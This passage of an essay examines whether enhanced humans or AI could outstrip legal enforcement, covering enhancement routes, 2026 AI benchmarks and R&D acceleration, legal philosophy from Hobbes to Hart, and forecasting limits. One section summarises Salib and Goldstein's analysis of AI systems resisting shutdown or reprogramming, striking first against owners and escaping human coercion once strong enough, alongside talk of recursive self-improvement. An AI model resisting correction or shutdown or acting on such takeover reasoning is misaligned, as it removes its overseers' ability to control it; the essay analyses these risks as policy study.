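2. Make a cell with that genome. Scientists might edit stem cells, select whole chromosomes, or repeatedly put cells through the genetic shuffling that normally produces eggs and sperm and keep the best results each time. He thinks that this step is probably not very hard, and that the repeated shuffling might cost around $100,000 and take a few months. But it depends on a way to trigger the shuffling in cells that keep growing in the laboratory, which does not yet exist.
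3. Know which chemical marks on the DNA a healthy embryo needs. These marks control which genes are active, and scientists only partly understand them.
4. Give the cell those marks. He calls this the main bottleneck.

A genome with the right DNA sequence but the wrong epigenetic marks would not develop into a healthy child. So no complete method for strongly amplifying intelligence exists today, and even a rich family or a government could not buy one.

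Editing an embryo directly would avoid some of these problems, because an ordinary embryo already has suitable marks. Edited children have been born, as Karavani and colleagues mention, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny individual effects, so a large gain would require many edits at once. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease and Boost IQ*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another company that tests embryos, says such editing "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has some interest in saying this, but Benson-Tilsen, who would like editing to arrive soon, also treats the technology as unfinished.

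If doctors could edit the brain cells of adults, they would not have to wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for this approach is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Getting the editing machinery into enough brain cells is difficult, and the machinery damages DNA. Many of the relevant genes also act in childhood and are no longer active in adults. If someone solved these problems, a 40-year-old finance director could become much more intelligent while already in a senior job.

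### Brain implants

Existing implants restore lost abilities. For example, wires placed in the brain can let someone with paralysis type or move a mouse pointer. This greatly helps the patient, but it doesn't make them more intelligent.

Anissimov's "super-Einsteins" needed implants with millions of electrodes. Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections, whereas implants in 2024 provided fewer than 10,000. He adds that electrodes kill more neurons than they record, so using a hundred times as many could do serious harm.

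Even with better electrodes, researchers would have to work out what to send through them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that a screen already delivers information to the brain and the visual system is very good at taking in words, so an implant that only delivered text would be an expensive alternative to reading. To upload a skill, an implant would have to connect it in the right way with what the person already knows and believes, and scientists are still far from understanding how the brain stores any of this.

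Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting neurons to other neurons, because the neurons might learn to use the link without anyone understanding the neural code. Surgeons could join distant areas of one brain, or the brains of two people. Joining two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, but he isn't sure the pair would be much better at hard problems than two colleagues who talk to each other.

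### The speed of AI

People who use powerful AI can get answers they could never have worked out themselves, and those answers have improved at a pace no biological method approaches. One of the clearest examples is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal and the rules by experimenting. The test's organisers tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them.

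When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date) scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on a setup adapted to the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 and 100 percent in November, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

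The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted setup it also keeps its earlier reasoning. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the organisers, who had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people even when it succeeded.

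ARC Prize observed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands how a game works plays it about as efficiently as a person. When a model is close to that understanding, a modest improvement can produce a huge rise in its score, so the jump from under 1 to 70 percent in eight months doesn't mean that AI became seventy times more intelligent. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a police interview.

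A broader measure shows a smaller change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main calculation, which uses an index of benchmark results, gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

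The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI has an advantage anyway.

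METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI itself, which helps researchers build the next model. This cause matters more for the future than the exact rate. The loop is shorter than Hibbard's loop of wealth and intelligence, because a better model can help build its successor within months. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on whether each round of improvement makes up for the growing difficulty of the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, with AI running the whole process, less than a year away. He also lists ways this could be wrong, including an unexpected bottleneck or a decision by the companies to stop.

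### Could enhanced humans keep up with AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that enhanced humans could keep up with AI. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T Ford came out. They write that it may be possible in principle to build a cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car, but engineers will build the racing car long before. They also argue that a person with an implant who could control ten computers by thought would still lose to an AI that controlled a million and worked ten thousand times faster.

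The comparison is persuasive mainly because of the timing. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will be an adult in the late 2040s. If AI kept improving at METR's estimated rate without accelerating further, it would make about as much progress while that child grew up as it would have made in forty years at the earlier pace. Biology also has limits that machines don't, such as skull size.

Yudkowsky and Soares still want human enhancement. They don't expect enhanced humans to defeat a superintelligence, but they think smarter people might find a way out of the danger. They don't consider enhancement a substitute for halting AI research. Benson-Tilsen has a similar hope and wrote in 2024 that there was probably enough time for enhancement. His plan needs several decades, and the results of 2026 make it harder to believe that AI developers will take that long to build a superintelligence unless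 someone stops them.

### Which routes could be sudden, and for whom?

| Route | Possible gain | Delay | Who would benefit first | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Small to moderate | Short | Any adult who took them | No known drug gives a large gain |
| Embryo selection | About 3 to 7 points | 20 years | Children of IVF parents who can pay | On sale |
| Repeated selection or many edits | 30 to 50 points in theory | Time to develop, then 20 years | Children of wealthy parents | Essential steps missing |
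| Gene editing in adults | 30 to 45 points at most | Time to develop | Volunteers | Delivery to the brain unsolved |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Time to develop | Surgical patients | Restore lost abilities |
| Exclusive use of AI | No equivalent in IQ points | Months | Staff of AI companies | In use |

Embryo selection is too weak and slow to surprise anyone. Repeated selection could produce a large gap between people, but its inventors would have to publish it or at least use it, and the children would then spend two decades in families, schools and clinics. Governments would almost certainly notice, though they might waste that time, as Millidge's idea of a warning period allows. The effect would be more abrupt if thousands of these children were born in the same year, because they would all enter universities and jobs together.

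A treatment for adults would give much less warning, because the recipients would already have careers, money and contacts. It could also stay secret for longer, since nobody would have to wait for a child to show unusual ability. The argument about law depends most on this kind of jump, but no drug, implant or method of editing adult brains can currently produce it.

AI is the only route that has already moved faster than most institutions, and people who can use a model before its release benefit first. Lorica mentions that METR examined performance data for unreleased models at Anthropic. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months while progress is twice as fast as before, its staff have a lead that would once have taken a year to build. The lead shrinks when the company sells the model to the public or a competitor catches up.

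Borrowed intelligence also has practical weaknesses. The finance director could use an exclusive model to plan her transfers and rehearse her story, but she would have to answer the detectives without its help unless she hid an earpiece. The model's information about her situation would be limited to what she had told it, and the company running it might have a record of every question she asked.

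## Does law depend on people being roughly equal in power?

The argument's third premise is that law relies on nobody being vastly more powerful than everyone else. Philosophers have defended versions of this idea since the seventeenth century, often with physical strength in mind.

### From Hobbes to Hart

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody would be safe without a government, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, through a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept a ruler who can keep the peace. Hobbes thought that minds were even more equal than bodies, because good judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. He made an exception for science, which he thought very few people had.

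A person with an enhanced mind would be a counterexample to Hobbes's claim that people are roughly equal in mental ability, but poison would still kill her. Her intelligence would protect her mainly by helping her discover a plot against her or turn the plotters against each other.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we chose to take. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need each other's restraint. If enhanced minds became strong enough, ordinary humans would be in the same position as these creatures. They could hope for kindness, but Hume observed that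 superior power had tempted Europeans to abandon both justice and compassion in their treatment of American Indians.

John Rawls included a milder condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His "circumstances of justice" are the conditions in which people can cooperate and need rules for doing so. Resources are moderately scarce, for example, and people's physical and mental powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. People can still differ greatly in talent, as long as others can combine to block any one person's plans.

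H. L. A. Hart's version is the most useful for thinking about enforcement. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he lists five obvious facts about human life:

- people can easily hurt one another;
- they are approximately equal in power;
- they care about others only to a limited extent;
- food, clothes and shelter are scarce;
- many people lack the foresight or willpower to keep to rules that benefit them.

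Given that people want to survive, these facts give them reasons to have rules against violence, rules of property and a way of making binding promises. Hart accepts that people differ even more in intellect than in strength, but he thinks nobody could dominate the rest for long without cooperation, since "even the strongest must sleep". (Nancy Kress's Sleepless do not have this weakness.)

In Hart's account, approximate equality gives each person a reason to accept limits, since nobody could expect to win a free-for-all. It also makes punishment workable, because the people who support the law are normally stronger together than any likely combination of criminals. Hart stresses that people might not have been roughly equal. If some were immensely stronger than the rest, they might gain a lot from aggression and little from compromise.

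### What would happen without equality

Hart expected that, under vast inequality, the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, in something like a protection racket. Several strong men would each gather a group of dependants, and the groups would sometimes fight, although the risk of defeat might keep an uneasy peace. The groups might still accept rules on matters they did not think worth fighting over.

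Hart thought relations between countries already illustrated this. States differ so much in strength that nobody can reliably punish the most powerful ones, and for centuries international law avoided issues that states considered vital. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, explains why Hart still regarded international law as law. An attack between states is public, its outcome is uncertain and other countries may join in, so states have reasons to hold back even without a world police force.

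A few enhanced people might restrain each other in a similar way, but only when they could see what the others were doing. An invasion is impossible to hide, but the finance director's transfers from the pension fund might go unnoticed for years.

Payandeh criticises Hart for comparing international law mainly with criminal and private law and neglecting constitutional law. Constitutional law matters here because it restrains a party far stronger than the people enforcing it. Governments in many countries obey judges who rule against them, even though the judges have no army. This is partly because a president who ignored the courts would need soldiers and officials to ignore them too. An enhanced ruler would have the same problem unless machines could replace those people.

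### How many people does it take?

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) responds to the fear that enhanced people would enslave or slaughter everyone else. It argues that modern societies have laws and institutions to stop groups of citizens from doing this, and that these institutions don't depend on everyone having equal capacities. Peaceful countries already include people with severe disabilities alongside brilliant scientists and champion weightlifters. Bostrom also points out that the tallest 90 percent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, but they don't.

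The example shows that having the power to destroy a group does not lead people to use it. It is less helpful for judging whether police could restrain someone who wanted to use it. Bostrom and Hart disagree less on that question than they first appear to, since Hart also accepts that people have very unequal abilities and claims only that nobody can dominate the rest alone.

A small model shows how large a difference in ability a society could withstand. Suppose that an enhanced mind has strength *k*, meaning that in some contest it can do as much as *k* ordinary people working together perfectly. Real groups don't work together perfectly, because their members hesitate, argue and repeat each other's work. Let *c* be the share of their strength that they manage to use. A group of *m* people can then contain the enhanced mind if:

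**c × m ≥ k**

If the mind is as strong as 1,000 people and the group uses a tenth of its own strength, it takes 10,000 people to contain the mind. London and New York each have far more police officers than that. The table gives the number of people needed in other cases.

| Share of strength used (*c*) | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
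| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

If several enhanced minds cooperated perfectly, their strengths would add together. At *c* = 0.1, a country of 60 million could then restrain about 6,000 minds of strength 1,000, or one for every 10,000 inhabitants. It could restrain many more if the enhanced people quarrelled or some of them joined the police.

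Nobody knows what *k* would be for a real enhanced person, and it would vary with the contest. The model also assumes that adding people adds strength. This is roughly true of searching a forest or guarding a building, but a thousand beginners voting on each move would still lose to a chess grandmaster. In a contest like that, *c* falls as the group grows. If doubling the group halves *c*, then *c* × *m* never rises, so no number of people is enough.

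However, enforcing the law seldom requires people to win that kind of contest. The detectives have to notice a mistake by the finance director, collect evidence and find her, but they do not have to invent a better fraud than hers. Two ordinary officers can then make the arrest. Her *k* might be 1,000 while she plans the transfers but about 1 during the arrest.

Bostrom makes an exception for a being, or a small group of beings, that could take over the planet. In the model, its *k* would exceed anything the rest of the world could bring together. He says anyone who wanted to create such a being would first have to make sure it was humane and free of psychopathic tendencies. People would have to rely on its character because nobody could enforce the law against it.

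### Breaking up the coalition

An enhanced mind might not need to match the strength of 10,000 people if it could stop them from acting together. Deception and prediction threaten the law mainly because they could lower *c*.

Suppose that half the people who could help against a threat notice it, half of those are willing to act, and 40 percent of their effort is useful. Then *c* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, the value used above. The finance director could reduce all three numbers by hiding the theft well, persuading her colleagues that the police are persecuting an innocent woman, and predicting where the detectives will look so that she can waste most of their time. If she cut each number to a fifth, *c* would fall to 0.0008, and enforcing the law against her would take 1.25 million people instead of 10,000, even though she would be no stronger than before.

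Hume described a coalition failing in this way. He wrote that men acting together have enough bodily force to keep women in subjection, but that women can usually break up the coalition through charm and skilful persuasion, and so come to share men's rights. This was much too rosy a description of 1751, when a married Englishwoman had few property rights of her own. The mechanism is plausible, but the example suggests that winning over individual opponents may leave their institutions largely intact.

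Institutions protect *c* because they spare people from organising afresh each time. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes laws as coordinating millions of people around expectations that they all understand. An officer who arrests a thief does not first have to ask whether the jailer will accept the prisoner or whether other officers will help. If one of them refuses, he risks a penalty, and his refusal rarely spreads. A deceiver who fools one detective therefore does little damage to the system. To lower *c* across a whole country, she would have to make officials doubt that other officials would do their jobs.

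Small groups have nevertheless dominated much larger ones. Hart observes that a ruling group can use the law to keep a subject group, even a larger one, in permanent inferiority. Its success depends on its weapons, solidarity and discipline, and on how well its victims can organise. Slave-owning societies had courts and property law, which served the masters. Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, goes further, arguing that Hart's five facts do not rule out a legal system that rests on coercion alone.

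A legal system can therefore exist even when the people it governs are not roughly equal in power, but the weaker group risks losing the law's protection. An enhanced elite could keep contracts and courts for its own members while using them to control everyone else.

### Power and moral status

People can have equal moral status, meaning that their interests and rights count the same, without having equal power. Killing a newborn baby is murder even though the baby has no power, and a dictator's enormous power doesn't make his life worth more than anyone else's.

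Theories that connect justice to power have trouble explaining why babies are owed justice. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to treating justice as a bargain between rough equals because this would exclude people with severe disabilities. If she is right, ordinary humans would keep their claims to justice however far they fell behind enhanced minds, although they might lose the means to enforce them.

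The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that enhancement could damage equal status. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he warns that giving up the idea of a special human dignity "leads us down a very perilous path". Bostrom interprets him as worrying that if new kinds of people existed, others would lose some of their moral status, perhaps babies, disabled people or all unenhanced humans, and that liberal democracy cannot survive without equal dignity.

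Bostrom answers that there is no fixed amount of moral status to share out. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people, and he sees no reason why including enhanced people should deprive anyone else of it. This history is encouraging, but those groups were asking for equality, and enhanced people might ask for a higher status than everyone else.

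Whether such a claim could be correct depends on where moral status comes from. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on moderate enhancement, notes that the philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that enhancement could raise it. On his view, everyone whose capacities reach the threshold for being a person has the same status, however far they exceed it. Rawls illustrated a similar idea with a circle, in which some points are closer to the centre than others but all are equally inside. The paper also mentions J. Gray's suggestion that radical enhancement could instead lower a person's status. It adds that some enhancements seem irrelevant to moral status, since someone who could run at 100 miles an hour would not matter more than other people.

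Thomas Douglas takes the possibility of beings above persons more seriously in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013). Most people think it wrong to kill one person to save several others, but many accept killing animals to save people. If enhanced beings stood as far above us as we supposedly stand above mice, it might be permissible to sacrifice an ordinary human to save one of them. Douglas argues that Buchanan's reply does not rule this out. His own reply, which would not reassure many ordinary humans, is that even if they lost some of their protection from harm, the overall distribution of protection among all beings need not become worse.

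People might act on a claim to higher status whether or not it was true. If judges accepted that enhanced lives mattered more, ordinary humans would lose legal protection even if enhanced people couldn't evade the police. But an enhanced person who believed in equal status would have a reason to obey the law even if she could always avoid punishment.

### Can unequal parties still bargain?

Salib and Goldstein apply this reasoning to AI systems that have their own goals and at least roughly human abilities. Under current law, such a system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system has a reason to resist. Each side does best by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the system would make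 little difference, because it already expects the owner to shut it down.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then trade, so each side would have something to lose from a war. In a simple example with invented numbers, a side that destroys its opponent gets 10 points, and if both attack, each gets 2. A round of honest trade gives each side 4 points, so two rounds are worth less than a successful attack, but three are worth more. If a successful attack were worth 100 points, trade would have to last at least 26 rounds to be worth more.

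Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would be giving something up, which would make the grant a believable sign that they intend to cooperate.

Another of their examples shows why the two sides need not be equal to gain from a peaceful deal. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If one side instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, it can expect 76 percent from a war and the weaker side only 4 percent. War would still destroy 20 percent, so both sides would gain from a peace that gives the weaker side between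 4 and 24 percent. This is very close to Hart's prediction that the weak would submit on the best terms available.

Salib and Goldstein think that these incentives would survive a large gap in ability. Even an AI system that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers, if its own time was more valuable elsewhere. But they accept that cooperation would break down if a system could defeat people with almost no losses and had no use for their work, because it would gain nothing from a bargain. It could also turn against people if they used energy that it needed more than their labour.

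Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to AI systems' rights to stop the systems from reaching that point. The law could forbid a system from improving itself without human oversight or buying weapons or political influence, and could fine it or bar it from certain trades if it disobeyed. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed instead training AI systems to want to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein also suggest making humans stronger, such as through brain implants or an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips. In the coalition model, the duties keep *k* down and the stronger defences raise the total on the other side.

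Unlike AI systems, enhanced humans can already own property and make contracts, so they have something to lose by breaking the law, unless frightened voters take those rights away as they do in *Beggars in Spain*. But the law has fewer ways to keep enhanced humans from getting stronger. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, to reproduce or to have full privacy, because these rights would let them grow stronger quickly, multiply or hide their abilities. People already have versions of all three rights. The US Supreme Court has called reproduction "one of the basic civil rights of man", although an enhanced person cannot copy herself overnight as an AI system could.

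## How much better could a smarter mind predict people and events?

World events, individual lives and opponents are hard to predict for different reasons, and intelligence does not help equally with all of them. A finance director planning to steal $40 million from a pension fund would have to predict all three. She wants to know what the market will do, because rising share prices would help hide the loss. She needs to know whether her assistant, who could expose her, will stay loyal for years. She also has to guess which transfers the auditors will check.

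### World events

Much of the best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, started in 2011. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities of events such as North Korea testing a nuclear device by a certain date. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 of them, who made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in two years.

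The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. If someone gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. The volunteers averaged 0.30 on the tournament's questions, while a forecaster who treated every possible answer as equally likely would have scored 0.53.

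Before they started, the volunteers took intelligence tests that measured pattern recognition and the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. Those with higher scores tended to make more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.22. Squaring that correlation shows that test scores can account for about 5 percent of the differences in accuracy. Political knowledge had the same correlation with accuracy, training had a slightly lower one (0.17), and working in a team had a higher one (0.30).

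The study probably understates the value of intelligence. Every volunteer had a degree, and on one test they did about as well as students at MIT, so the study compared clever people with slightly cleverer ones. Short tests also measure intelligence imprecisely, which weakens any correlation. As a rough extrapolation, though, suppose the same straight-line relationship held far beyond the volunteers' range. The finance director, three standard deviations above the volunteers' average on the tests, would then be about 0.66 standard deviations above their average at forecasting, and would beat roughly three-quarters of the 743.

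Practice seems to narrow the gap. The correlation between scores on the pattern-recognition test and accuracy was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and only 0.10 for the last 50. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent across four years of tournaments. The training taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. Ability and practice contributed largely separately to accuracy, so an enhanced person who also practised would keep some of her lead.

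After the first year, the project named its 60 most accurate people, about the top 2 percent, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If they had merely been lucky, their results should have slipped back towards the average.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared forecasts made at different stages of a question's life. These are the average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

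| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. The tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average, so this is a substantial advantage, and it would be very useful to a criminal or a government. But it didn't come from intelligence alone, because the project selected these people for their past accuracy and then let them work together.

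Everyone did worse when the outcome was further away, including the superforecasters, whose error score in the first week was more than three times their score in the last. Over several years, the advantage of expertise may almost disappear. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, began asking professionals to predict events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence. According to Mellers and colleagues, the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance.

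### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics, but in late 2026 they are about level with the best human forecasters. If reasoning helped as much in forecasting as it does in mathematics, they might be far ahead of people.

The benchmark ForecastBench scores people and AI systems on the same scale. As the economist Tim Harford explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who gives everything a 50 percent chance scores 50. Ordinary people average 62.8, the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. The best forecasters of either kind are therefore far from omniscient. Someone could match the superforecasters' score by always giving a 68.9 percent chance to whatever turned out to be true.

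*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) describes several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs the benchmark, had projected parity for November 2026 in an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so AI may have reached parity slightly early.

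The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

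The forecasting site Metaculus gives professionals and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professionals faced a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 in the summer tournament. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding forecasters does not always improve accuracy.

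In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that AI generally has worse judgement than people but makes up for it by doing far more research. In half an hour, a system can do work that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. This advantage comes largely from finding more evidence, which raises the information limit, and also from reasoning better about the evidence everyone has. An enhanced person who could read only a little faster than other people would have less of this advantage.

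On some questions, forecasters may already be close to the limit of what the available information allows. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters, human and machine, against those prices. After correcting for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better than copying the price. The price combines what many people know, so a clever forecaster with no private information may have little to add.

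Equal scores in 2026 do not prove that AI has reached a ceiling, because the bots were far behind a year earlier and may soon pull ahead. If there were a ceiling, their scores would stop rising while the models kept getting better at other things. It is too early to tell whether that is happening.

The tournaments also leave out the predictions that matter most to someone with a plan. The finance director wants to know whether the auditors will find a discrepancy if she sends the money through Cyprus. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

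Working out what an action would cause is harder still. People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often, but umbrellas don't cause rain. One research project tests causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real institution such as a pension fund.

Forecasters of both kinds have also been poor at predicting AI itself. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year, and it did. Past frequencies are a poor guide to a sudden jump, so forecasts about enhanced people might have the same weakness, including those enhanced people made about one another.

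Any lead from AI forecasting may also be short. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, while Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate of nine months. Within a year, the detectives could probably buy forecasts as good as the ones the finance director used.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. The weather is the standard example. Suppose that errors double every two days. An error of one unit becomes two units after two days, four after four days and 1,024 after twenty days. A forecaster who measured the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would therefore gain only about twenty days before her errors grew as large as everyone else's. In general:

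**extra days = doubling time in days × log₂(improvement in precision)**

A millionfold improvement would buy about forty days, and a billionfold improvement about sixty. Each extra twenty days costs another factor of a thousand.

Real forecasts would probably improve less than the formula implies, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend forecasts of daily weather by up to five days, compared with between six and seven under the formula.

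A smarter forecaster could build a better model of the atmosphere or invent better instruments. But once the model was nearly right, further intelligence would barely improve her forecasts without more precise measurements, and each improvement in measurement would let her predict less further ahead than people might expect. She could often do better by asking an easier question. Chaos makes it impossible to say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January.

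Nobody has measured how quickly errors in a political forecast double. Some political events clearly depend on small accidents, such as the wrong turn in 1914 that led Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver to stop the car near the Archduke's assassin. Others can be predicted well in advance, such as an ageing population's need for more pensions, which will arise whoever wins the next election.

### Individual lives

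If intelligence and data were enough to predict how someone's life would go, the Fragile Families Challenge should have shown it. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues described it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The organisers used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each. They gave researchers the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction, while keeping the answers for many of the families secret.

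Of the 160 teams that submitted predictions, many used complex machine learning. The best predictions accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in grades and in material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills, and about 5 percent of the variance in the other four outcomes. For the first two outcomes, the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every child. For the other four, it was less than 3 percent smaller. A simple formula using four facts about each family did nearly as well as the winners.

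The teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whatever method they used. If some teams had been much better at reasoning from the data, they should have got many of those families right. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information. For example, a survey taken when a child is nine may contain no sign that a parent will die three years later. For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

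A much larger dataset has brought better results. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) trained an AI model on Danish records of health, work, income and addresses covering millions of people, then used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group in which half had died, the model was right about 78 percent of the time, well ahead of earlier methods.

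That would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because far fewer than half of middle-aged people die within four years. Suppose 1 percent die, and the model is right about 78 percent of both those who die and those who survive. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 78 of the 100 who die but wrongly flag 2,178 survivors, so only about one in 29 of the people it flagged would die. An insurance company could profit from such predictions, but they would be little help to someone who wanted to know whether a particular colleague would die.

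Predicting where that colleague will be next Tuesday is far easier. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. They calculated that an ideal method could predict a person's location about 93 percent of the time, because people mostly move between a few familiar places. A patient private detective with the same records would also get close to that limit.

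The finance director can therefore learn her assistant's routine, but however hard she thinks, she can't know whether he will fall out with her in four years. She could instead try to make her prediction come true. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, says the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Paying off the assistant's debts might secure his loyalty better than studying his character, but that depends on money and persuasion.

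### Opponents

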